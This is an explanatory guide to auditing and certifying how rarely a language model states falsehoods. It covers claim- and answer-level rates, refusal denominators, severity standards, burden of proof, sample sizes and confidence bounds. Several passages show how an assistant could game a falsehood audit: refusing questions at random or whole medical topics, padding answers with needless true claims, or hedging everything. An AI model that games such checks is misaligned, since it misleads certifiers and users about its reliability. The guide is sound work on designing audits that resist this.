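# How to audit and certify a low falsehood rate in a language model

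## What a falsehood-rate audit has to show

A falsehood-rate audit tests whether a language model states falsehoods rarely enough to meet a standard. The person or organization running the audit (the certifier) checks the factual claims in a sample of the model's answers, then uses the results to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The model passes if this upper estimate is below the threshold, the highest rate the standard allows.

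Falsehood rates are worth auditing because so many people read what language models write. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, a project page from the British fact-checking charity, cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion users a month for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results. With that many readers, even a small error rate produces a great many errors, and some do more harm than others. In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit, using questions about how to vote in the American midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays NPR's report that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of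 the findings, but any standard still has to deal with the gap between the two percentages.

### The proposal to certify truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness and set up institutions to check it. It argues that someone who hears a falsehood from an AI system may believe it and end up worse informed. They may instead distrust the system, and if they cannot tell its false answers from its true ones, they have to discount both. A certificate, if the system deserves it, lets people rely on answers without checking each one.

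A standard that forbids false statements is easier to enforce than one that requires honesty, in the sense that the system states only what it believes, because the certifier can compare a statement with the world without examining the system's internals. Evans and colleagues thought honesty would be very hard to verify for an arbitrary system, which might not have beliefs in any clear sense. They also saw a perverse incentive. If training rewards a false statement and punishes only insincerity, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A standard could instead forbid only harmful falsehoods, as much human law does, but proving harm means tracing what happened after the statement, which is expensive, and the victims of a deception may never find out about it.

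Nobody can build a system that is always right, so the proposal requires only that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The definition refers to likelihood because the judges, too, have only evidence to go on. The feasibility condition excuses a system whose information was all misleading, as well as mistakes that no AI system of the day could have caught. Feasibility is judged by what AI systems in general can do, because a developer could otherwise escape blame by releasing a weak system.

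A strict negligence standard requires two verdicts on every statement, one on whether it is true and one on what other systems would have known. A falsehood-rate audit drops the second verdict. It counts every false claim and uses the threshold to allow for excusable error. This simplification is harsh on a system whose users happen to ask about matters on which the best available evidence was misleading, but it means the certifier only has to establish whether each claim is false.

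The allowance for falsehoods can't be zero. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on hallucination (a model's plausible inventions), proves that within its framework a model avoids hallucination entirely only if it never ventures beyond the statements it has observed. Otherwise, it hallucinates in proportion to how much it ventures beyond them. The theorem is about idealised models and gives no figure for a working assistant, so somebody has to measure the assistant's rate.

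Evans and colleagues distinguish certification, which evaluates a system before release, from adjudication, which happens after release when someone challenges a statement or a system. Certifiers have to guess what users will ask. Adjudicators see real conversations, but mostly ones that somebody reported, and these don't show how often the system makes false statements. The paper therefore also suggests searching perhaps the first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has complained.

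They also separate the average case from the worst case. The average case, which a falsehood-rate audit estimates, is how often the system states falsehoods over some body of use. The worst case is the most severe falsehood that a determined search can get the system to produce. A system could pass the audit comfortably and still respond to some strange input with an outrageous falsehood.

### Why a quiz score is not enough

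The usual way to measure a model's accuracy is with a quiz such as SimpleQA, a fixed set of short factual questions with one agreed answer each. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on it. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to the remaining 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The two models are nearly equal in accuracy, but o4-mini is wrong almost three times as often. Anthropic reports a milder version of the same trade-off for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains on closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

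Even with a quiz, people can disagree about which column of the results to use, but the rest is settled. The list of questions is finite, each answer contains one thing to check, the answer key exists before the model starts, and a hard quiz produces plenty of errors to count. The certifier has none of these advantages in open-ended use.

Users can ask a model anything, so an auditor has to choose which questions to test, and that choice can determine the verdict. On 28 August 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models had given its staff misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Two days later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) described a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The questions were built on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots mostly debunked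 them. Both results can be right, because each test used a different collection of difficult questions. Neither collection is a sample of what people ask on an ordinary day, so neither result, nor the average of the two, is an error rate for ordinary use.

An audit also has to show how long the answers are. A chart that OpenAI published with GPT-5 shows between 5.9 and 7.7 correct claims per response for four models on ChatGPT traffic, or roughly 6.5 to 9 claims in total when incorrect ones are included. An answer of that length can contain an error and still be mostly right, so the share of claims that are false is far lower than the share of answers with an error, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* points out.

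Most of these claims have no answer key, so someone has to determine whether they are true after the model has made them. Often that person can look up the answer, but the right answer can depend on who is asking. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of the charity's chatbot benchmark, found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Informed people also disagree on some questions, such as the effect of minimum wages on unemployment (an example from Evans and colleagues), without anyone having made an obvious mistake.

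Finally, errors in ordinary use are much rarer than on a hard quiz. On ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on, 4.5% of the claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, while a smaller model in the same family got 26% of SimpleQA questions wrong. The models and tools differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but nobody could have worked out either figure from the other. Evans and colleagues note that if a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, estimating the frequency takes at least thousands of inputs, too many for people to check by hand. That pushes the certifier towards AI graders, which also make mistakes.

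Fixed questions are still useful because repeating them can show when a model changes its answer from one day to the next, which a random sample of traffic would rarely reveal. For ten weeks, Full Fact's team put the same questions to leading models every day, and for the first report they annotated the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. But Full Fact chose the questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested civic topics, so the error rate on those 22 can't be assumed to hold for other questions.

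### The statistics in one small example

Suppose a public library's telephone enquiry desk gave 50,000 answers last year, and the council wants to know whether fewer than 5% of them were wrong. The 50,000 answers are the **population**, the whole collection the council is asking about. An inspector draws recordings of 200 answers by lot, so that every answer has the same chance of selection. This is the simplest form of **random sample**. Six of the 200 answers, or 3%, are wrong.

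A different 200 recordings would have given a different count, perhaps four or nine. This variation is called **sampling error**. It shrinks as the sample grows, and because it comes only from the random draw, the inspector can calculate how large it is likely to be. **Bias** is a systematic error in the method, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If the inspector had listened only to calls that led to complaints, the error rate would have come out too high, and 2,000 such calls would have given a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate.

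OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model's factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. OpenAI cautioned that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production. The test is a reasonable way to compare Astra with its predecessor on hard cases, but it cannot measure how often either model errs in normal use, no matter how many flagged conversations it includes.

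In the library example, the inspector can use the six errors in 200 to calculate an **upper confidence bound** of about 5.8%. The method for calculating this bound gives a number at or above the true rate in at least 95% of audits. That 95% accounts only for sampling error. If the recordings came from the complaints file, the bound would also be biased, and the calculation would not reveal it.

The inspector also needs a **null hypothesis**, a starting assumption for the evidence to overturn. Suppose it is that the desk is not good enough, meaning that 5% or more of its answers were wrong. Six errors are too many to overturn this assumption, because a desk with an error rate of exactly 5% would show six or fewer in about one sample in eight, which is too often to rule out such a desk with 95% confidence. (The bound of 5.8% leads to the same conclusion, since it is above 5%.) The desk therefore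 does not pass, even though only 3% of the sample was wrong and the desk may well be fine. If the inspector had presumed the desk good until the evidence showed otherwise, it would have passed with the same six errors.

### A hypothetical assistant and its two standards

Now put a language model in place of the desk. Imagine a general-purpose assistant whose answers contain about eight checkable claims each, in line with OpenAI's counts. A claim is one statement in an answer that a checker can judge true or false by itself. The developer wants a certificate, and the certifier will grant it only if the assistant meets two standards, each at 95% confidence:

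- fewer than 1% of its checkable claims are false;
- fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 contains a severe falsehood, meaning a false claim that could cause serious harm to someone who acts on it.

Over a million answers, that allows just under 80,000 false claims, and just under 100 answers with a severe falsehood.

Evans and colleagues also wanted standards to concentrate on severe falsehoods, but by "severe" they meant claims that any well-informed person would judge obviously far from the truth. A polling date that is wrong by one day isn't severe in that sense, but it can keep someone from voting. Defining severity by the harm a falsehood could cause also avoids their objection to a harm standard, because the certifier doesn't have to trace what actually happened to anyone.

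The 1% limit is close to what developers already report. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including law and tax, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access identified the errors. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Full Fact argues that AI companies should not evaluate their own products. But independence alone would not be enough, because rates near 1% are hard for anyone to certify. A rough audit can expose a system that gets 10% of its claims wrong, but if the true rate is 1.2%, a grader that misses one error in five lowers the measured rate to 0.96%. A lucky sample or a slightly too easy set of queries can also bring the measured rate below 1%.

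Severe falsehoods are hard to measure because they are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none. If the rate is twice that, the chance is still about 80%. A clean sample of that size therefore barely helps distinguish the two rates, and the certifier needs either tens of thousands of answers or a more efficient way to find severe falsehoods.

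The certifier makes its decisions in roughly this order. It first sets the target rate by defining which errors count, out of how many claims or answers, and over what use. It then sets the burden of proof and the number of answers needed to meet it. Next it has to obtain queries that resemble real use, and decide whether to draw extra ones from subjects where errors are likely or dangerous. Once the answers are in, someone must split them into claims and decide how to check each one, what to do when human fact-checkers disagree, and how much of the checking to give to an AI grader, whose own error rate must then be measured. If errors come in clusters, the calculation must correct for this. The result holds only for one configuration (the model version with its instructions, tools and settings), so the certifier must record that configuration, along with the date as of which a claim counts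 as true. It must also keep the test queries from developers, who may otherwise train the next model on them. Finally, the certifier computes the two upper bounds, compares them with 1% and 1 in 10,000, and writes down what the certificate covers and when it expires.

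## Deciding which rate to estimate

Two competent certifiers could test whether fewer than 1% of the same assistant's checkable claims are false and get different figures. The standard leaves five things open: the unit to count (claims, answers or whole conversations), what to divide by, what makes a claim false, how much more heavily to weight a dangerous error than a trivial one, and whose use of the assistant to average over. The falsehood rate is undefined until the certifier settles all five, and the choice made on any one of them can turn a fail into a pass.

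### Claims, answers and conversations

Suppose the assistant gives three answers. The first makes 2 claims, one of them false. The second makes 8, all true. The third is long and makes 30, one of them false. The claim-level rate pools everything, which gives 2 false claims out of 40, or 5%. In general, if answer *i* contains Mᵢ checkable claims and Fᵢ of them are false, then over *n* answers

claim-level rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / (M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ)

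Another option is to calculate an error rate for each answer and average those rates. Here the average of 50%, 0% and 3.3% is 17.8%. This method gives every answer equal weight, so a claim in the two-claim answer counts 15 times as much as a claim in the long one. The average is also undefined if any answer contains no checkable claims, because that answer's rate is zero divided by zero. The response-level rate is 67%, because two of the three answers contain at least one false claim.

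All three figures are correct. The 5% is the chance that a randomly chosen claim from the assistant's output is false, and the 67% is the chance that a person who asks something gets at least one false claim. The 1% standard for the hypothetical assistant uses the pooled rate. With eight claims per answer, an assistant at that limit would have an error in about 7.7% of its answers if errors were independent, and in fewer if they clustered.

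Padding an answer with true claims lowers the pooled rate but leaves the reader just as misinformed. If an eight-claim answer contains one false claim, adding eight true claims that nobody needed cuts its error rate from 12.5% to 6.25%. Padding can't improve the response-level rate, but that rate penalizes an assistant for long answers even when the questions call for them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses both units on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader marking the errors. The first three columns below are from the chart OpenAI published with it, and the last column is calculated from them.

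| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but slightly worse per answer, perhaps because it makes about one more claim per answer. Gaps this small may be sampling error, but the size of an improvement also depends on the unit. gpt-5-main improves on GPT-4o by 26% per claim and 44% per answer, and gpt-5-thinking improves on o3 by 65% per claim and 78% per answer.

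The two percentages in each row use different definitions of error as well as different units. OpenAI's claim-level figure includes minor errors, while its response-level figure counts only major ones. The share of gpt-5-thinking's answers with an error of any size must be at least 4.8%, and it can't be above 34%, since there are only 0.34 incorrect claims per answer on average. We can't narrow that range from the chart. A certifier who publishes both rates should apply the same definition of error to each, or readers will attribute differences in severity to answer length.

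With GPT-5.5 the two units moved apart. OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Take answers of eight claims with a 10% claim-level rate. If errors fall independently, 57% of the answers contain one. Now cut the claim-level rate by 23%, to 7.7%, and let the answers grow to ten claims. The share with an error is still 55%. (This treats OpenAI's figure as a 23% cut in errors. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be correct" is impossible for any model that was already right more than 81% of the time, which is a good reason to publish the rates themselves.)

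A response-level rate can be lower than a claim-level rate. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked whether the software packages named in their code existed. An invented package name is a false claim and a security risk, because an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it. Across the models, 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions were invented, but 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained an invented one. Many answers named no package, so there was less than one mention per answer on average.

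In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per answer. It refused or returned no usable code on 31.5% of the prompts, and these responses counted as answers without an invented package. Without them, its per-answer rate rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, and it moves from lowest to third lowest.

Conversations are a natural unit for rare harms. If 1 answer in 10,000 contains a severe falsehood, then as many as 1 in 500 conversations of 20 answers contain one. An auditor who measures conversations must also decide whether a repeated falsehood is one error or several. Churilov counted every mention, so the total of 1,098 for Claude Haiku 4.5 covers only 605 different invented names. For the hypothetical assistant, the certifier counts a claim once per answer, even if the answer repeats it. If the claim returns in a later answer, the certifier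 counts it again, because the user has another chance to act on it.

### Dividing by questions the model did not answer

An assistant can avoid false claims by not answering, and SimpleQA results for two models show how much the falsehood rate then depends on the denominator. On that test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini abstained on 1%. The rows below all use the same three percentages that OpenAI published for each model.

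| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

Dividing by attempted questions makes the two models look fairly similar. With either of the other denominators, o4-mini looks about three times as bad.

The bottom row is what Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call the "hallucination rate". Their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, they define

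hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the right one. It is a poor guide to how often users meet falsehoods, because it leaves out the questions the model answers correctly. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and get 10 wrong. One gets 80 right and abstains on 10, so its hallucination rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The other gets 20 right and abstains on 70, so its rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The more knowledgeable model has four times the hallucination rate, although both state falsehoods equally often.

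Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the October revision of the benchmark, has a different leader on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54. Fable's net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable, the most accurate model, therefore stated more than four times as many falsehoods as Carbon.

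A model needs hardly any knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. This means it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, which would be true whether it got many right or almost none.

### Why the rate needs a usefulness floor

The hypothetical assistant could improve its rate in this way under both standards. Suppose that 1.4 of its answers in 10,000 contain a severe falsehood, which is clearly over the limit. If it starts declining three questions in ten at random, and refusals count as answers, the rate falls to 0.98 in 10,000 and the assistant meets the limit without becoming any more reliable. Random refusals don't change the claim-level rate, because they remove true and false claims in equal proportion, but selective refusals can lower that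 rate too.

Sometimes a certifier should want a model to lower its falsehood rate by declining to answer. An assistant that declines when it would probably have been wrong helps its users, and OpenAI argues that scoring should penalise confident errors more than abstentions. But the falsehood rate can't distinguish this assistant from one that declines any question that is awkward.

A combined score such as the Omniscience Index doesn't solve the problem. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model that never answers scores 0, the same as a model that is right half the time and wrong half the time. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth against the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, but the developers weren't trying to pass an audit. A combined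 score also hides the falsehood rate, which is what the certificate is about.

It is better to keep the falsehood rate as it is and add a **usefulness floor**, a minimum amount of correct help that the assistant must give. The certifier might require a correct and substantive answer to at least 90% of the questions that a fact-checker can answer from public sources. Someone has to identify these questions before seeing the assistant's answers, and should leave out requests that the assistant ought to refuse. The number of correct claims per answer, which OpenAI reports, is easier to measure, but using it as the floor would reward padding.

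The floor has to hold separately in each subject where severe falsehoods are likely. If it applied only overall and medical questions made up 5% of the traffic, the assistant could refuse every one of them, avoid many of its severe falsehoods, and still clear 90%. The answer rate is also estimated from a sample, so the certifier needs a lower confidence bound above 90%, just as it needs an upper bound below the threshold for falsehoods.

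### What counts as a false claim

The definition of a falsehood can change the rate substantially, even when the facts are easy to check. Earlier versions of the package study compared names with lists from 2025. They also counted some correct code as false, because the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. Churilov rechecked the same output against the live registries, with a rule for import names, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, for example, fell from 4.62% to 3.63%.

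Most of what an assistant tells people can't be checked against a registry, and some of it isn't a claim at all. An audit can count a sentence as a claim if a reasonable reader would take it as information about the real world. This test excludes "Lisbon is prettier than Madrid", which is an opinion, but includes "Most visitors prefer Lisbon", which a survey could show to be false. It also excludes a story that the user asked for, but includes a note after the story about which of its battles really happened. "Take two tablets every hour" is grammatically neither true nor false, but a reader will take it to mean that the dose is safe. If the audit ignores such instructions, it won't hold dangerous advice to the severe standard.

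Hedged claims are harder to judge. "The deadline may be 5 October" is arguably true even if the deadline is 1 October, so a certifier who judges hedges literally gives the developer a reason to put "may" in front of everything. But ignoring every hedge penalizes an assistant for admitting real doubt. One compromise is for the fact-checker to ignore general hedges, such as "may", "I believe" or a disclaimer at the foot of the answer, and judge the claim underneath. If the assistant identifies a specific doubt, for instance that two official pages give different dates, the certifier treats the dates as a partial abstention, excluding them from the falsehood rate but counting them against the usefulness floor. The fact-checker should still check that the two pages disagree, because that is itself a claim. If the assistant gives a probability, such as 70%, no single case can show it to be wrong.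 The certifier would have to collect many such statements and see whether about 70% came true, which is a separate measurement.

A quotation can contain two claims. If an answer reports that the mayor called a bridge safe, the fact-checker always judges whether the mayor said this. The fact-checker also judges whether the bridge is safe, but only if the answer relies on the mayor's word, for example by recommending that the user drive across. An answer that quotes a falsehood to correct it has made no error. The same reasoning applies to false premises in the question. If a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school and the assistant gives reasons, it has asserted that he failed, and the audit should count that as false.

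### How much severity should matter

The simplest way to allow for severity is to weight each error, perhaps 1 for a minor slip and 1,000 for a severe falsehood, and divide the weighted total by the number of claims. This produces a single number, but nobody can derive the weights from data, and a reduction in minor errors can offset an increase in dangerous ones. With these weights, an assistant could offset one additional severe falsehood by making 1,000 fewer minor slips.

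An unweighted rate is no better, because severe falsehoods barely affect it. In 10,000 answers the hypothetical assistant makes about 80,000 claims, so one more severe falsehood raises the claim-level rate by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The assistant therefore has to meet two separate standards, and doing well on one can't make up for failing the other. The severe standard counts answers that contain a severe falsehood, rather than individual claims, because two severe falsehoods in one answer usually endanger the same person in the same way. The fact-checker should also judge severity in context. A statement that ibuprofen is safe may be a minor oversimplification in most conversations, but it is a severe falsehood when the user has just mentioned kidney disease.

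### Whose questions, and with which tools

Every rate is an average over some collection of questions, and changing the collection can reverse how models rank. Half of Churilov's prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. On both sets of Stack Overflow prompts, GPT-5.4-mini invented a smaller share of its package names than any other model. On the two machine-written sets, its share was the highest on one and tied for the highest on the other.

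The error rate also depends on which tools the assistant can use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it announced that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. That figure was measured with search on, where the share of such answers fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative drop of about 6%. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI described the model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. For the card, it counted incorrect claims and answers with a major error, so the definition of error and the settings may each explain some of the difference.

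Like the GPT-6 Astra card, the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 use user-flagged conversations. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that this should give any new model a small edge, because the conversations are its predecessors' failures. A new model that was no better overall would still get some of them right and make its mistakes elsewhere. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured both whether an answer contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged ones significantly less often, and selecting conversations where earlier models failed could by itself produce some of that gap.

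The hypothetical assistant's certificate covers the questions its users ordinarily send, answered with the tools and settings they ordinarily have, and every question has equal weight. Someone who sends 200 questions a week therefore counts 200 times as much as someone who sends one. If programmers send most of the questions, the rate will mainly reflect how the assistant does on code. A certifier more concerned with the typical user could calculate a rate for each user and average those rates, but that would be a different target rate, and the 1% limit would have to be reset.

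## Setting the burden of proof and the sample size

Once the certifier has defined the target rate, it has to decide how many claims to check and how many errors to allow. The calculations below assume that every verdict on a claim is correct and that errors are independent, so that one false claim doesn't make another more likely. Real audits satisfy neither assumption, so they usually need larger samples.

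### Who has to prove what

The certifier starts from the null hypothesis that the assistant isn't good enough, meaning that at least 1% of its claims are false. At 95% confidence, an assistant whose actual falsehood rate is exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and a worse assistant has a smaller chance.

The certifier could instead presume that the rate is below 1% and fail the assistant only if the sample makes that implausible. Nearly every assistant then passes if the sample is tiny. With ten claims, it takes two errors to fail, because an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% would make at least one error in about 10% of such samples. An assistant that gets 5% of its claims wrong makes fewer than two errors 91% of the time, and one that gets 10% wrong does so 74% of the time. If the developer had to show that the rate is below 1%, ten claims could never earn a pass,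 since even ten true claims are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

The two nulls can also lead to different verdicts in much larger samples, as they did in the library example. With 299 claims, a developer that bears the burden of proof passes only if the sample has no errors, but under the reverse null it passes with up to six.

Radiation surveyors face the same choice when they check whether materials and equipment can be released. Guidance from the US environmental regulator, EPA (2015), describes how errors increase when a survey has too little power (too small a chance of rejecting a false null). Surveyors who presume contamination hold back more clean equipment, and those who presume cleanliness release more contaminated equipment. The agency doesn't rule out presuming cleanliness, and a review by its science advisers, EPA (2025), supported including that option in the agency's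 survey manual.

The null hypothesis also determines whether a developer benefits from a small sample. A developer that has to prove its model's falsehood rate is low has a reason to pay for more checking, but if the audit has to prove that the rate is too high, the developer has a reason to keep the audit small. In *Precaution*, the American campaign group Beyond Pesticides argues that pesticide regulation has this problem. In practice, the group says, the regulator registers a pesticide unless someone demonstrates unreasonable harm, and the rules demand statistically significant evidence of harm without requiring tests powerful enough to find it.

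Lawyers have argued for decades about the general principle of putting the burden of proof on firms. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends it because it makes firms research the risks of their products. Cass Sunstein and other critics consider the principle paralyzing, inflexible and extreme.

One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that people who trust an undeserved certificate stop double-checking and may never learn that an answer misled them. The developer also knows the system best and profits from the certificate. But a wrongful fail leaves would-be users with whatever they had before, which may be worse, and a small developer may not be able to afford the thousands of checked claims that a large one can. The hypothetical certifier puts the burden on the developer, mainly because checking more claims then makes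 wrongful fails rarer while the risk of a wrongful pass stays at 5%. If the null hypothesis were instead that the model meets the standard, the developer would have no reason to pay for the extra checking that prevents wrongful passes.

The 5% limit on wrongful passes is a convention. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead derives the amount of evidence needed from the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to the harm of a needless delay. By Kaur's formula, a regulator who considers the unsafe release 100 times as harmful, and who initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, needs 915 trials without a failure. Only 299 such trials would shift the odds toward the 0.5% rate by a factor of about 4.5, since a system at 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing them without a failure and a system at 1% has a 5% chance. The method makes the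 certifier's priorities explicit, but unlike the 5% limit, it depends on the starting odds, and a developer and a regulator are unlikely to agree on those.

### The smallest sample that can earn a pass

The cheapest way to pass is with no errors at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent claims are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier needs this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* equals the threshold *t*:

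(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − t)

For a threshold of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the certifier has to check 299 claims and find every one of them true. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it gives 29,955.8, so the certifier needs 29,956 answers without a severe falsehood. At eight claims per answer, that means looking through about 240,000 claims.

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − t) is close to −t when *t* is small, the required sample is about 3/t. Conversely, if *n* trials produce no errors, the upper confidence bound is about 3/n. This is the **rule of three**, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) gives a typical example. Language models translated plain-language descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs,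 and revised their output until it passed an automatic check. All 604 cases ended without an error, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture.

Existing test suites are often big enough for a 1% limit but far too small for the severe standard. Seven of the eight suites in Kaur's review have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100.

A test plan that allows no errors can reject a model that meets the target, because one chance failure is enough. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) used 299 trials to certify that a model reads every event in a very long input correctly at least 99% of the time. With no failures, the guaranteed success rate is only 0.003 percentage points above 99%. A single failure lowers it to 98.4%, and a plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to certify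 99%.

### The upper bound when the sample contains errors

To allow for errors, the certifier needs a bound that works for any count. The usual choice is the **Clopper–Pearson upper bound**. If *x* of *n* claims are false, it is the rate *u* at which a sample would have a 5% chance of containing *x* errors or fewer:

Σ C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, …, x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* claims are false. The certifier rules out any rate above *u*, because *x* or fewer errors would then have less than a 5% chance. With no errors, the equation reduces to u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as in the zero-error plan. Otherwise, a computer finds *u* as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. This method gave the bound of 5.8% for the library's enquiry desk, with six errors in 200.

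Introductory textbooks teach a simpler method based on the normal curve. With p̂ = x/n as the observed rate, the upper bound is

p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula fails when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, both terms are zero, so a single true claim would appear to prove an error rate of 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give this failure as one reason not to use normal intervals in small evaluations of language models.

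Larger samples don't reliably fix the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided 95% version of the interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. When a sample has exactly one error, which happens about 15% of the time, the extra trial shortens the interval just enough to exclude 0.5%.

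Statisticians often recommend two other methods. The Wilson bound also uses the normal curve, but it calculates the sampling error from the rate under test instead of the observed rate, so it stays above zero even when the sample contains no falsehoods. The Jeffreys bound is a Bayesian method that combines the sample with a weak prior assumption about the rate. It equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. The table applies each method to the 1% limit.

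| Method | Upper bound, 0 errors in 299 | Upper bound, 1 error in 299 | Fewest error-free claims that earn a pass | Chance that an assistant at exactly 1% passes with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.997% | 1.58% | 299 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0.90% | 1.49% | 268 | 6.8% |
| Jeffreys | 0.64% | 1.30% | 191 | 15% |
| Normal | 0% | 0.88% | 1 | 99% |

Even with 299 claims, the normal method would pass an assistant that made one error. An assistant with a falsehood rate of exactly 1% has a 20% chance of making at most one error in such a sample, so its risk of wrongly passing would be four times the nominal 5%.

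Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. This is good advice for putting error bars on a benchmark score, but the simulation averages over all accuracies and treats misses in both directions alike, whereas a certifier is concerned with misses in one direction and with error rates near zero.

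Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, tested one-sided bounds with samples of 30. The Clopper–Pearson bound's coverage never fell below the stated 95%, though it often exceeded it. The Jeffreys bound's coverage fell well below 95% at some true rates close to 0 or 1. Liu and Kott also warn that a method with good two-sided coverage may do poorly for one-sided bounds, because errors in the two directions can offset each other in a two-sided interval.

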